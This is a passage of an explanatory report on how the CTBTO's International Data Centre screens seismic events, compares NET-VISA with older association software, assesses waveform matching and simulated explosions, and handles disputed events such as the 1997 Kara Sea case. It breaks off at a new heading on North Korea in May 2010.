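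For the 2009 test, Anderson and Selby used measurements from the International Seismological Centre, with an mb of 4.62 and an Ms of 3.687 from 27 stations. This gives Z = 0.467 / 0.392 = 1.19. About 12 percent of explosions would score at least that high, so the event stays on the list. In the commonly used formula, the whole error shrinks as stations are added, and Anderson and Selby found that this formula would have screened out the test even with the new slope. For example, if the 0.15 were also divided by 27, Z would be 4.9, and fewer than one in a million explosions would score that high.

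At 97.5 percent confidence and with many stations, Anderson and Selby's figures imply the line

Ms = mb − 1.4 + 1.96 × √0.15 = mb − 0.64.

With the IDC's magnitudes, this puts the line for the 2009 test at 4.51 − 0.64 = 3.87. The measured Ms of 3.56 is well below it, and so is Koch's higher value of 3.74. Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov (2021), in *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, list the IDC's magnitudes for all six tests, which makes it possible to try both lines on each. A plus sign means that the explosion falls on the earthquake side:

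| North Korean test | mb | Ms | Distance from old line | Distance from new line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2006 | 4.08 | Not measured | — | — |
| May 2009 | 4.51 | 3.56 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| February 2013 | 4.92 | 3.95 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| January 2016 | 4.81 | 3.92 | +0.11 | −0.25 |
| September 2016 | 5.09 | 4.17 | +0.01 | −0.28 |
| September 2017 | 6.07 | 4.91 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

With the old line, only the largest test would have been clearly on the explosion side. The January 2016 test would have come especially close to being set aside as an earthquake, since it was 0.11 above the line and the tolerance, calculated as before, would have been about 0.13.

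The new line screens out fewer earthquakes than the old one because it is higher for every event below about magnitude 6.2, and the gap is widest for small events. In the IDC's statistics, the share of REB events that the software tested but did not screen out rose at about the time the line changed, from 3.9 percent in 2009 to 10 percent in 2010 and 14 percent in 2012. Villagrán and colleagues do not give a reason for the rise, but a more cautious line would have had this effect.

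The revision did not explain why the North Korean tests had such strong surface waves. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (Selby, 2015) describes the physical basis of the test as still "not fully understood" and the IDC's criteria as experimental and provisional. India's test of May 1998, by contrast, had an mb of 5.0 and an Ms of about 3.3, which put it 0.75 below the old line. An explosion at a new site can evidently differ a lot from those used to set the rule. Anderson and colleagues had only 59 explosions in their 2011 calibration data, all Soviet, Chinese or French.

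Bowers and Selby suggest relying less on past explosions. Seismologists could instead look for events that are unusual compared with a region's earthquakes, then study those closely. Earthquake records are plentiful, and seismologists wouldn't have to predict what the next nuclear test will look like. However, an unusual event may not be an explosion, and this approach would miss an explosion that looked like an ordinary earthquake.

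Even a well-placed line depends on matching the surface waves to the right event. The IDC's software does this automatically. In *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin*, Condon, Keeble and Selby (2022) found that it can attach waves from a very distant event to a closer one. If it attached strong waves from a distant earthquake to a small explosion, the explosion's Ms would be too high and the software might screen it out.

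### The sorting rule

The software gives each event a score for every test it can apply. A positive score means that the event looks natural by that test. It then goes through four conditions in order and stops at the first that fits. Villagrán and colleagues give the share of events they expect in each category, and the daily numbers below assume 35,000 REB events a year, or about 96 a day:

| Condition, in order | Category | Share | Events per day | In the screened bulletin? |
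| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mb is below 3.5 | Not considered | 35% | 34 | Yes |
| No test produced a score | Insufficient data | 19% | 18 | Yes |
| At least one score, none positive | Not screened out | 14% | 13 | Yes |
| At least one positive score | Screened out | 32% | 31 | No |

The screened bulletin therefore keeps about 68 percent of events, or 65 a day. Only 13 of these were tested and not cleared. The other 52 were too small to test or had data that were too poor. An event's presence in the screened bulletin is thus little reason to suspect it.

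Keeping untested events still matters, because an explosion can easily be one of them. Explosions tend to produce weak surface waves, which makes their Ms hard to measure. The IDC has no Ms for North Korea's first test. If the depth test gave no score either, the rule would have put that explosion under "insufficient data". Nearby earthquakes can also make an explosion's Ms hard to measure. Surface waves from an earthquake in Afghanistan hid those from Pakistan's test of 30 May 1998.

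Larger events are easier to screen out. In the data for 2012 to 2024, the share screened out rises from about 45 percent just above magnitude 3.5 to about 95 percent for the largest events. The share with insufficient data falls from 38 percent between magnitudes 3.5 and 4 to about 2 percent for the largest events, because large events produce surface waves that many stations can measure.

The filter is therefore least useful for small explosions, which a state would have the best chance of hiding. An unmuffled one-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan or Nevada would fall between magnitudes 4 and 4.5, where roughly 40 percent of events stay on the list, about half of them for lack of data. The software does not test events below magnitude 3.5, which by the National Research Council's formulas corresponds to about 54 tonnes in Kazakhstan and 185 tonnes in Nevada.

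As the network has improved, the filter has screened out a smaller share of events. Events below magnitude 3.5 grew from about 22 percent of the REB in 2001 to more than 35 percent in recent years, as the network found more small events. Over roughly the same period, the share of the REB that remained in the screened bulletin rose from 58 to 68 percent, though it tends to fall to between 60 and 65 percent in years with an extraordinary earthquake.

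The rule is cautious about missing data, but one positive score is enough to remove an event, whatever the other tests show. Each added test can therefore increase the risk of wrongly clearing an explosion. If two independent tests each had a 2.5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 4.9 percent. Anderson and Selby discuss one solution, which is to make each test stricter. With two tests, each would need a limit of about 1.3 percent to keep the total at 2.5 percent.

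They also discuss combining the evidence from all the tests into one score. This could keep an explosion from being set aside because one test misjudged it, but it could also leave some deep earthquakes on the list. Suppose the depth test gives an explosion only a 1 percent chance of looking so deep, while Ms:mb gives a neutral 50 percent. The combined figure is about 3 percent, too high to clear the event at the 2.5 percent limit, although the depth test alone would have cleared it.

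### Why the IDC does not use the P/S test

The IDC calculates and stores a fourth score, from the regional P/S test, but does not use it. The test compares the strength of P and S waves at stations roughly 330 to 1,900 kilometres away. An explosion mainly pushes rock outwards, which favours P waves, while an earthquake makes rock slide sideways, which favours S waves. The test could help with small events, whose surface waves are often too weak to measure, but a working group of member states decided against using it because it could cause the IDC to screen out an explosion.

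There is good evidence that the test can work. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) compared the six North Korean nuclear tests with six small aftershocks that followed the last two. At frequencies above 4 cycles per second, the two groups were more than ten standard deviations apart, so the chance of confusing them was negligible. However, the study covered only 12 events at one site, and it warns against assuming that ordinary earthquakes in the area would separate as well.

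The P/S test is hard to apply reliably around the world. Rock affects P and S waves differently from region to region, so each station needs corrections based on past events. Bowers and Selby describe a single source whose P waves varied in strength by a factor of 20 across a network in Kyrgyzstan. They also report that an automatic system assigned the wrong waves to Pakistan's nuclear test of 28 May 1998, which made the P/S test appear to fail.

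The sorting rule makes such errors more dangerous. Because any positive score removes an event, adding a test can only remove more events. An explosion-like P/S ratio could not restore an explosion that Ms:mb had wrongly removed. The working group's decision therefore makes sense under the existing rule, even if the P/S test is usually right. A different rule could use P/S only to keep events on the list, or could require two tests to agree before removing an event. Specialists can still use the ratio to study individual events, including a disputed one from June 2020.

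### A more accurate way to recognise explosions

A newer method uses how rock moved at the source. Seismologists describe this movement with six numbers, called a *moment tensor*, which they estimate from the recorded waves. If they ignore the size of the event, each moment tensor becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Explosions and earthquakes cluster in different places on this sphere.

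Hoggard, Scealy and Delbridge (2024), in *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere*, found that the clusters are stretched in some directions and fitted them with elliptical shapes instead of the round ones used in earlier methods. Their classifier calculates which cluster a new event is more likely to belong to. On 140 known explosions in the United States, the new approach raised the share classified correctly from 82 to 99 percent, according to LabOnline's *Underground nuclear tests now 99% detectable, scientists say* (2024). It also recognised all six North Korean tests, which is encouraging because they took place far from the American sites.

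The method classified 98 percent of earthquakes correctly. About 62 REB events a day have a magnitude of at least 3.5. With a false alarm rate of about 2 percent, the method would wrongly flag about one of them a day, compared with the 31 that the present rule keeps. This comparison favors the new method because it assumes that every event has a usable moment tensor. Many small events are recorded too poorly even for the existing tests.

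For a filter, the rate at which explosions are misclassified as earthquakes matters more. Hoggard and colleagues report that the method misclassified two of the 140 explosions, one of which was a 1983 nuclear test code-named Crowdie. That is 1.4 percent, but with so few explosions the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5 percent. Adding the method to the IDC's present rule would create another way to lose an explosion, which was the objection to P/S. Using it to decide which of the remaining events to examine first would be safer, because a mistake would delay the study of an explosion but would not remove it from the list. Hoggard and colleagues propose using the method alongside other tests.

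### Who uses the screened bulletin

Few users subscribe to the screened bulletin. Villagrán and colleagues report that the IDC has 15 subscriptions to it, compared with 117 to the REB and 31 to the SEB, which adds categories but removes nothing. They suggest that the lower numbers may reflect less interest in the SEB and the screened bulletin.

Distrust is one possible reason. The National Research Council states that the United States does not rely on the CTBTO's screening to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. But the figures count automatic emails, not how much people use each list. There are also less troubling explanations. The screened bulletin leaves out only about a third of the events, and anyone with the SEB can remove those by category. Some users may not know much about the screened bulletin, since the IDC's training courses for national centres do not cover how the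 IDC makes the two lists.

A state also needs the full list to check the filter, because an explosion that the software wrongly screens out will still be in the REB and the SEB, but not in the screened bulletin.

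## Can better software reduce the analysts' work?

NET-VISA, the program due to replace Global Association at the International Data Centre (IDC), misses roughly half as many events as the older software, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of any analyst time saved. When analysts used NET-VISA as an extra source of suggestions, it probably gave them more work. Waveform matching, a different method, finds still more small events and could add more work again.

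### How NET-VISA explains the detections

Global Association builds events with rules and tolerances. NET-VISA instead looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections, using Bayes' rule:

P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

The left side is the probability of a set of events, given what the stations detected. It is proportional to the product of two things: how probable those events were before anyone looked at the data, and how probable these detections would be if the events had happened. Arora and colleagues calculate both from a model with four parts:

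- **Events.** About 4.6 events happen per hour, with ten times fewer for each step up in magnitude. A map gives the probability of each location.
- **True detections.** For each station and type of wave, the model gives the chance of a detection, which depends on the event's size, depth and distance. It also predicts the arrival time, direction, slowness and strength, and how far measurements usually stray from these.
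- **False detections.** Each station has its own rate of detections caused by noise.
- **Trailing signals.** The shaking after a wave arrives dies away unevenly and can trigger further detections, which make up as much as half the total. Without this part of the model, the program would invent events to explain them.

NET-VISA treats the station software's label for a wave as another measurement that may be wrong. Global Association cannot change that label, and mislabelled waves contributed to misses such as the one off Chile.

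There are far too many possible sets of events to try them all, so NET-VISA searches step by step:

1. It takes a detection, assumes that it is a P wave from a shallow event, and uses its direction and slowness to work back to a rough place and time.
2. It tries places within 5 degrees of that point and keeps the event that best fits the detections.
3. It assigns each detection to the event it fits best, or to noise.
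4. It tries 100 random changes to each event's place, depth, time and size, and keeps the best.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 many times, then deletes events that do not explain the detections better than noise does.

This search can settle on a good explanation and miss a better one, because it mostly accepts only changes that improve the result.

### A three-station example

The event score compares two explanations of the same data. In one, the event happened. In the other, it did not, and its detections were noise or trailing signals. With one type of wave per station, the formula is

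score = P(event) × Π (p × f₁/f₀) × Π (1 − p)

The first product covers the stations that detected the event and the second covers those that did not. For each station, p is the chance of detecting the event. The ratio f₁/f₀ is how many times more probable the measurements are if the event caused them than if it did not. NET-VISA deletes events with a score below 1.

Suppose P(event) is 1 in 10,000 for an event of a certain size at a certain place and time. Stations A and B have detections that fit it, but C does not:

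| Station | Chance of detecting the event | What happened | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | Measurements fit the event 500 times better | 0.8 × 500 = 400 |
| B | 50% | Measurements fit the event 200 times better | 0.5 × 200 = 100 |
| C | 95% | No detection | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 |

With A and B alone, the score is 400 × 100 / 10,000 = 4, so the program would keep the event. Including C reduces the score to 0.2, so the program deletes the event. If C had only a 10 percent chance of detecting the event, its factor would be 0.9 and the score would be 3.6, so the program would keep the event. Global Association would not count the missing detection. If A and B were both arrays, their detections would give the event the 3.6 points it needs to enter SEL3, the list from which analysts start.

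Arora and colleagues give the scores for a real case, the small event north of New Zealand that SEL3 put in the wrong place. They use logarithms, so the factors add up and the cut-off is 0. The row for everything else is the remainder, which includes the event's size and the stations that did not detect it:

| Part of the score | NET-VISA's version | SEL3's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Australian station | 12.6 | 13.0 |
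| Second Australian station | 14.8 | 15.1 |
| Third station | 8.8 (New Zealand) | 1.2 (Argentina) |
| Location | −9.9 | −17.2 |
| Everything else | −10.3 | −13.9 |
| Total | 16.0 | −1.8 |

Both versions explain the Australian detections well. SEL3's version is less likely because it explains the Argentine detection hardly better than noise does, and because few earthquakes happen where it places the event. The New Zealand detection was an S wave with no P wave before it. Global Association's rules do not allow this, but NET-VISA can accept it because a station may have missed the P wave.

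### What the tests found

In the test week of March 2009, NET-VISA found 88.5 percent of the events in the analysts' Late Event Bulletin (LEB), compared with 69.7 percent for SEL3. Among the 164 events above magnitude 4, it missed 13 and SEL3 missed 22. The improvement was largest for events with the poorest data. When all the detecting stations lay within a 90-degree arc, NET-VISA found 77 percent of events and SEL3 found 49 percent.

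The IDC made its own comparisons with the official Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB). The table gives the share of REB events found (overlap) and the share of automatic entries left unmatched (inconsistency):

| Period | Found by SEL3 | Found by NET-VISA | SEL3 unmatched | NET-VISA unmatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three months from June 2012 | 75.0% | 86.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| 27.5 hours after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake | 69.3% | 80.0% | 38.2% | 1.6% |
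| July 2018 to July 2019, in operation | 69.75% | 86.36% | 55.90% | 52.54% |

NET-VISA has an advantage in these comparisons because it can start an event from auxiliary stations, while Global Association uses them only to support events that other stations have established. But the reviewed lists favour SEL3, because analysts built those lists from it.

The Tohoku result matters most for the workload because analysts fall furthest behind after great earthquakes. SEL3 had 461 unmatched entries in those 27.5 hours, while NET-VISA had 14. With NET-VISA, analysts would also have had to add 216 REB events instead of 331. After the 2004 Sumatra earthquake, SEL3 proposed so many events that normal analysis was impossible, according to *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026).

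NET-VISA did this well even though its model assumes that events are independent and noise levels stay the same, which suits aftershocks badly. A great earthquake can raise the noise for days, so much that most stations can barely detect some magnitude 6 aftershocks. The program may then wrongly count missing detections as evidence against a real event. Arora and colleagues suggest adding the current noise level to the model. The Tohoku test needed a machine with 160 processor cores to keep up with the data.

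### Sixteen years from workshop to approval

The idea came out of a workshop in March 2009, and the IDC introduced the program gradually. In an early test, analysts checked about a day of its output. The IDC then ran it beside the existing software for three months in 2012 and later simulated all of 2013 offline.

Two analysts then spent five days trying the way of working that the IDC had in mind. Staff removed the events that analysts had originally found by scanning, then showed the two analysts NET-VISA's suggestions. They accepted 75 of the 177 suggestions, or 42 percent, and 33 of the 75 had enough evidence for the REB. Scanning had already found some of these events, so the three-day re-examination, which left the scanned events in place, was a stricter test of what NET-VISA could add.

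Routine use began in July 2017 with two analysts and data from the primary seismic stations only. All analysts started using it with the data for 1 January 2018, and the IDC added the other kinds of station in June. Analysts still reviewed SEL3 first, and only afterwards used the NET-VISA button to show events they had not yet seen.

This order made the trial safe, because SEL3 could still supply any event that NET-VISA missed. It also let the IDC count the events that analysts accepted from NET-VISA. But analysts still had to work through all of SEL3, correcting and rejecting events, which prevented most of the possible reduction in their work. At least until early 2020, the older software also decided which auxiliary recordings to request, so NET-VISA had to work with data chosen to fit another program's events.

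By June 2023, the IDC was testing a version that replaced the older program at all three automatic stages (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023, *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*). Member states' experts discussed six presentations on the replacement before their working group approved it in 2025. CTBTO's account of the decision gives no date for the change or estimate of the hours it would save. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake*, from June 2026, still describes SEL3 as the analysts' starting point, but its description of the processing relies on the 2012 manual.

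States can also use NET-VISA. The IDC includes it in a free software package for national data centres, according to *IDC Software for NDCs, Status and Future* (Keda, Graham and Villagrán). A state could therefore check whether the program finds an event with different settings or with data from additional stations.

### Has it saved any time?

The published figures show that analysts record more events with NET-VISA, but not that they work fewer hours. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared three periods of 1,200 days, two before all analysts had the NET-VISA button and one after. The LEB grew by 4.6 percent, or about seven events a day, and the number of events found by scanning rose by 17.9 percent. SEL3 shrank slightly over the same years, which they attribute to fewer earthquakes, so a rise in natural activity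 does not explain the increase.

At roughly 37 minutes for each saved event, seven more events a day add about four hours of work. Analysts also have to examine the suggestions they reject. The extra work produced a more complete list, which may well be worth the time.

Replacing SEL3 could change this. The operational rates for 2018–2019 imply the following for every 100 events in the REB, if each match pairs one entry with one event:

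| For every 100 REB events | Starting from SEL3 | Starting from NET-VISA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic entries to review | 158 | 182 |
| Entries that match an REB event | 70 | 86 |
| Entries with no match | 88 | 96 |
| REB events still to find | 30 | 14 |

With NET-VISA, analysts would review 24 more entries but would have to find about 16 fewer REB events themselves. Only about seven of the 24 would be unmatched. The change would save time if building an event from scratch takes much longer than correcting one, which seems likely. NET-VISA also attaches more waves to each event, so analysts should have fewer to add by hand.

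Replacing SEL3 with NET-VISA's own list would apparently give analysts only about 7 percent fewer entries to review than using SEL3 plus NET-VISA's suggestions. SEL3 had 149 events a day in 2013, and NET-VISA added about 35 suggestions a day in the five-day trial, making 184. NET-VISA's own list had 171 events a day in 2013. The estimate is rough because these figures come from different days and versions, and it leaves out entries from the other scanning tool. Ali and colleagues recommend the replacement and say it could reduce scanning time, but they do not estimate by how much.

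Some of NET-VISA's additional events will never reach the official list, the REB, even if they are real, because detections from auxiliary stations don't count towards inclusion. From July 2018 to September 2019, NET-VISA used detections from an auxiliary station on Crete 5,050 times for events in and around the eastern Mediterranean, compared with 331 times in SEL3. The program can therefore give analysts many small, valid events that take time to correct and end up only in the LEB.

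More than half of NET-VISA's entries still do not match an REB event, so a filter could help, such as the classifier that Cohen and colleagues tested on the first automatic list. A better workstation could also save analysts time on every event, whichever program lists it. CTBTO is testing an analysis interface from the United States, and 25 national data centres gave feedback on it in a trial that ended in July 2025.

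### Ten false alarms for one miss

A program that lists more events will usually find more real ones and also make more mistakes, so its developers need a way to compare the two. IDC staff used the rule

cost = 10 × missed events + false events.

If a miss counts as much as ten false events, SEL3 scores about 10 × 30 + 88 = 388 for every 100 REB events and NET-VISA about 10 × 14 + 96 = 236, where lower is better. NET-VISA would still score lower if a miss counted the same as a false event, so this comparison hardly depends on the weight of ten. The weight matters more when the options are close. IDC staff used this rule to decide how much recent data NET-VISA should learn from, and 60 days gave the lowest score.

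The rule also implies how doubtful an event can be and still belong on the list. If the probability that it is real is q, leaving it out has an expected loss of 10q and including it has an expected loss of 1 − q, so including it is better when q is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. NET-VISA uses a much stricter cut-off, a score of 1, which means that the event is as likely to be real as not under the model. That is the right cut-off if both errors are equally bad. If the scores are reliable, a ten-to-one rule would lower the cut-off to about 0.1. The list would then be longer, and analysts would have more false events to reject.

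The rule also doesn't measure the analysts' time directly. If rejecting a false event took ten minutes, the rule would allow 100 minutes of work to gain one real event. That could be worthwhile for an unexplained event near a former test site and too long for another small aftershock in Japan, but the rule gives both the same weight.

### Learning from the analysts' decisions

The version in use since 2018 relearns much of its model each week from the latest 60 days of the LEB, so it can inherit the analysts' omissions. When analysts miss a real event, its waves remain in the data but aren't linked to any event, and the program learns to treat them as noise or trailing signals.

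NET-VISA may also overestimate how often stations detect small events, and so count missing detections too heavily against them. It learns detection rates from events on the analysts' list, and an event normally needs signals from three stations to be listed. Small events that only one or two stations detected are therefore mostly absent. No published test seems to have measured either effect.

The version that the working group approved learns from a much longer period. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, describe training it on five to ten years of data and then using the same settings for a year or more. Their main reasons are that the frequent updates could fail and interrupt operations, and that settings from a longer period should be more stable. In a test on about eight weeks of data, the share of LEB events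 that the program found rose from 77 to 78 percent, according to Shashkin's poster.

A longer training period reduces the effect of a temporary lapse. Two bad months after a great earthquake would make up all of a 60-day training set but less than 2 percent of a ten-year one. The longer period does not help with a kind of event that analysts have missed for the whole ten years. A fixed model is easier to check because the program that staff tested is the one that runs for the rest of the year, but it will be slower to adapt when a station gets new equipment or its surroundings become noisier.

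### Explosions where earthquakes are rare

NET-VISA's map of likely locations could make it worse at finding an explosion in a quiet region. In the 2013 version, 99.9 percent of the probability comes from the locations of past events. The other 0.1 percent is spread evenly over the whole Earth, so no location is impossible. Far from any past event, the model therefore assigns about a thousandth of the probability it would if all places were equally likely.

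A factor of 1,000 lowers an event's score by about 6.9 points on the logarithmic scale. In the New Zealand example, each Australian detection added 13 to 15 points, so one more good detection would easily make up for that loss.

The developers made a similar argument when colleagues asked whether NET-VISA could find events in places with no past earthquakes. They pointed to North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013. Its location score was −12.7, but its total score was 821.5 because so many stations detected it. Location scores for all the events in that year's trial ranged from −4.4 to −23.8, so the same explosion would have scored about 810 even at the least likely of those places.

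This is convincing for an explosion of magnitude 4.9, but less so for one that only three or four stations detect. SEL3's version of the New Zealand event had a total score of −1.8. With the location score from NET-VISA's version, the total would have been 5.5 and the program would have kept the event. Location can therefore determine whether the program keeps a weak event. North Korea's location score was near the middle of the range, so it was not an extreme case.

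The map also helps the program choose the more plausible of two locations when few stations detect an event, as it did near New Zealand. This makes the list more accurate for most events. To keep this benefit and still guard against the danger, the IDC could recalculate each rejected event's score with an even map. Analysts could then review any event that was rejected only because of its location.

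### Waveform matching

Two events at nearly the same place often produce recordings with nearly the same shape, even if one is much smaller. *Waveform cross-correlation*, or waveform matching, uses this similarity to find weak signals. The software takes the recording of a known event, called the *master event*, and slides it along new data. At each moment it calculates

r = Σ xy / √(Σx² × Σy²),

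where x is the motion in the master recording and y is the motion in the new one. The result is 1 for signals of identical shape and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If the master recording has the values 3, −4 and 1, a signal with the values 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1 gives r = 1, although it is only a tenth as strong. Noise with the values 3, 4 and 1 gives −0.23. Real comparisons use several seconds or even minutes of data, so a chance match is much less likely than with three values.

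The software then looks for sudden rises in r, much as the ordinary detector does in the motion itself. If several stations have matches at times that fit one source near the master event, the software proposes a new event there. The method can lower the detection threshold by a factor of about ten, or a full unit of magnitude.

It is uncertain how many events this would add. Kitov (2026), in *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025*, says the method can find 50 to 100 percent more events than the REB contains, all meeting the REB's own standard. That would make the list one and a half to two times as long. CTBTO staff earlier estimated that the REB lacks 50 to 70 percent of detectable events, which would make a complete list two to three times as long as the REB. Kitov bases the claim on studies in which IDC analysts reviewed the results, but the method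 works where events repeat, so the worldwide gain could be smaller.

If the gain applied worldwide, the REB would have roughly 50 to 95 more events a day. At 37 minutes each, they would add 30 to 60 hours of analyst time per day of data to a first pass that already takes more than 70 hours. The saving per event would have to be very large to offset this. Bobrov and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale in 2012 and had to settle for a random sample of the proposed aftershocks.

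More analysts would not solve the problem for the weakest events. Kitov points out that many of the signals are so deep in the noise that analysts cannot see them. Analysts therefore cannot confirm or reject these events in the usual way, and the evidence has to come from statistics.

Kitov therefore tested the method on random noise, using 20 master events from the Kamchatka region in eastern Russia. The method produced almost no events, which suggests that chance alone does not explain the ones found in real data. In a second test with the same master events, however, signals from the 2011 Tohoku earthquake produced many false events in Kamchatka. The false events disappeared when Kitov added 12 master events from the Tohoku area, which matched the signals better. The method is therefore more reliable when its library includes events near every strong source, not just in the area under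 study.

The need for a library is also the main weakness of waveform matching for test monitoring. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) explains that it has been slow to spread because it cannot detect events where none have occurred before. A state's first test at a new site might have no suitable master event. Kitov mentions two partial remedies, a worldwide grid of about 42,000 master events and artificial recordings where real ones are lacking. The 2017 paper combines waveform matching with ordinary location methods in one model, so it can also find events in new places.

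Earlier explosions at a known test site provide good master recordings. Researchers have used those from North Korea to search for smaller events nearby. CTBTO is also preparing matching software for when a state asks the IDC to study a particular event in detail. Matching takes far less labour in these cases than in routine processing, because analysts compare only one event with the archive.

### Testing with simulated explosions

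Six North Korean tests are too few to show how reliably a program finds explosions, but simulation can provide hundreds. A program that missed 1 percent of explosions would have only a 5 percent chance of finding all 300 explosions in a simulated set.

Kushida and Le Bras (2021) describe such a test in *the performance of a Bayesian automatic waveform event associator (NET-VISA)*. They calculate the detections that an imaginary explosion should produce, insert them among a day's real detections, and check whether Global Association and NET-VISA find the event. The smallest explosion that a program can find at a given place is its minimum detectable magnitude there, and repeating the test around the world produces a map for each program. They use one day with normal activity and one with many earthquakes, which can show how much harder it is to find an explosion among aftershocks. The abstract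 gives no results.

These maps could show whether explosions in quiet regions have to be larger for NET-VISA to detect them than for Global Association. The result would depend on how realistic the simulated detections are. If the simulation uses the same travel times and detection probabilities as NET-VISA's model, the test will be unusually easy for NET-VISA. Simulated detections also skip the step in which software picks the signal out of the noise, and they leave analysts with no recording to examine. Adding an artificial waveform to the raw data would test the whole process, including whether an analyst who sees the event saves it or rejects it.

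## What happens when an event is disputed?

The International Data Centre (IDC) reports where and when an event happened, and each state decides for itself what caused it. Nobody has the authority to settle disagreements between states about the cause. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for formal questions and on-site inspections, but neither is available until the treaty enters into force. A dispute therefore ends only when the evidence persuades nearly everyone. That happened with an event in the Kara Sea in 1997, but not with an alleged Chinese test on 22 June 2020.

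### Who decides

The National Research Council divides test monitoring into four tasks: detecting an event, locating it, identifying it as an explosion or something else, and characterising it. Characterising an explosion includes estimating its yield and working out whether it was nuclear and who was responsible. The CTBTO detects and locates events but leaves member states to identify and characterise them.

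This division comes from paragraph 18 of Part I of the treaty's Protocol, which requires the IDC to use both automatic processing and human analysis but leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the states. Osugi (2026) adds in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the treaty has no provision for calculating an explosion's yield.

A state can base its judgment on the raw data, the IDC's bulletins and the work of its own experts. It can ask the IDC for technical advice about a particular event, or for a special analysis that includes data from outside the network. The IDC attributes such an analysis to the requesting state but gives it to all members. A state can also use its own intelligence but may be unwilling to share it. The National Research Council warns that secrecy may limit the diplomatic use of US national monitoring, and sees the international data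 as a common basis for discussion in such cases.

In practice, the CTBTO sometimes goes beyond reporting data and assesses what an event was. Its screening software labels some events as natural, and in February 2026 its head said publicly that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the disputed date. No state has to accept that assessment.

### What the treaty would add

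Article IV of the treaty encourages states to try to clear up a suspicion by asking questions before they request an inspection. A state that receives such a question from another must answer within 48 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, or if the accuser prefers not to ask, an on-site inspection would go as follows:

1. A state submits a request based on data from the international network, its own technical monitoring or both.
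2. The Executive Council, which has 51 member states, decides within 96 hours. Approval takes at least 30 votes.
3. Inspectors arrive within six days of the request.
4. They search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. They can look for disturbed ground, record aftershocks and test for radioactive gas.
5. Within 25 days of the approval, they send the Council a progress report. The inspection then continues, for up to 60 days in total, unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it.
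6. A majority can also extend the inspection by up to 70 days or allow the inspectors to drill.

The Council would then discuss the findings and could take the matter to the United Nations. Because of the vote in step 2, an accusation alone is not enough to open a military site to inspectors, but a state with enough allies on the Council could block an inspection.

The treaty also includes voluntary measures to prevent misunderstandings. For example, states can give notice of chemical explosions larger than 300 tonnes, such as very large mine blasts.

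None of this is in operation, although the CTBTO rehearses inspections. In November 2025 it announced that Namibia would host its next large field exercise, according to its *Press Releases*. States can still make their own arrangements. Rombach (2026) recounts in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* that the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the American test site in Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

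### The six North Korean tests

Almost no one disputed that North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 had taken place. The network detected all six, and North Korea announced each one. They took place at a known site, and even the smallest had a magnitude of 4.1.

North Korea's announcements helped because seismic waves alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. Monitoring stations found radioactive gas after some of the tests but none after the test of May 2009. Without the announcement, a sceptic could have argued that the 2009 explosion was chemical, though assembling and hiding several thousand tonnes of explosives would have been difficult.

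Smaller events near the test site were harder to explain. On 3 September 2017, a second shock came eight and a half minutes after the last and largest test. More than a week later, seismologists still disagreed about whether a collapsing tunnel, a landslide or something else had caused it, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Stumped by Mystery Shock after North Korea Nuclear Test*. Later analysis suggested that the cavity left by the explosion had collapsed. The Seismological Society of America describes two more events, on 23 September and 12 October, about eight kilometres from the site. Their signals did not look like those of explosions, but the researchers could not tell whether the events were landslides, collapses or shallow earthquakes that the test had triggered.

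The tests have also made the area harder to monitor. Phelan (2026) reports in *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* that scientists have recorded 1,399 local earthquakes since the testing began, far more than the area had before. Anyone looking for a very small explosion there now has to tell it apart from frequent small earthquakes.

### The Kara Sea, August 1997

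On 16 August 1997, stations in northern Europe recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested many of its nuclear weapons. American intelligence noticed activity at the test site around the same time. Before the end of the month, US officials told reporters that Russia might have carried out a secret test.

Seismologists undermined most of the case for a nuclear test when they located the event more accurately, under the Kara Sea about 130 kilometres from the test site. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University then compared it with an earlier nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya, using recordings from the same station in Finland. In *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, published in Nature in October 1997, they reported that the new event had much stronger S waves relative to its P waves, as an earthquake normally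 does. An array on Spitsbergen had also recorded a smaller event from the same area about four hours later, which looked like an aftershock.

In November, after a panel of outside experts had reviewed the evidence, the CIA concluded that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site. It did not say for certain whether the event was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion, but the accusation no longer depended on the answer.

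The officials' mistake was understandable. They had a rough location and a separate report of activity at the test site, and each made the other look more suspicious. The activity was real, but it was not evidence about an event 130 kilometres away. Public evidence that people outside the US government could check changed minds.

### North Korea, May 2010

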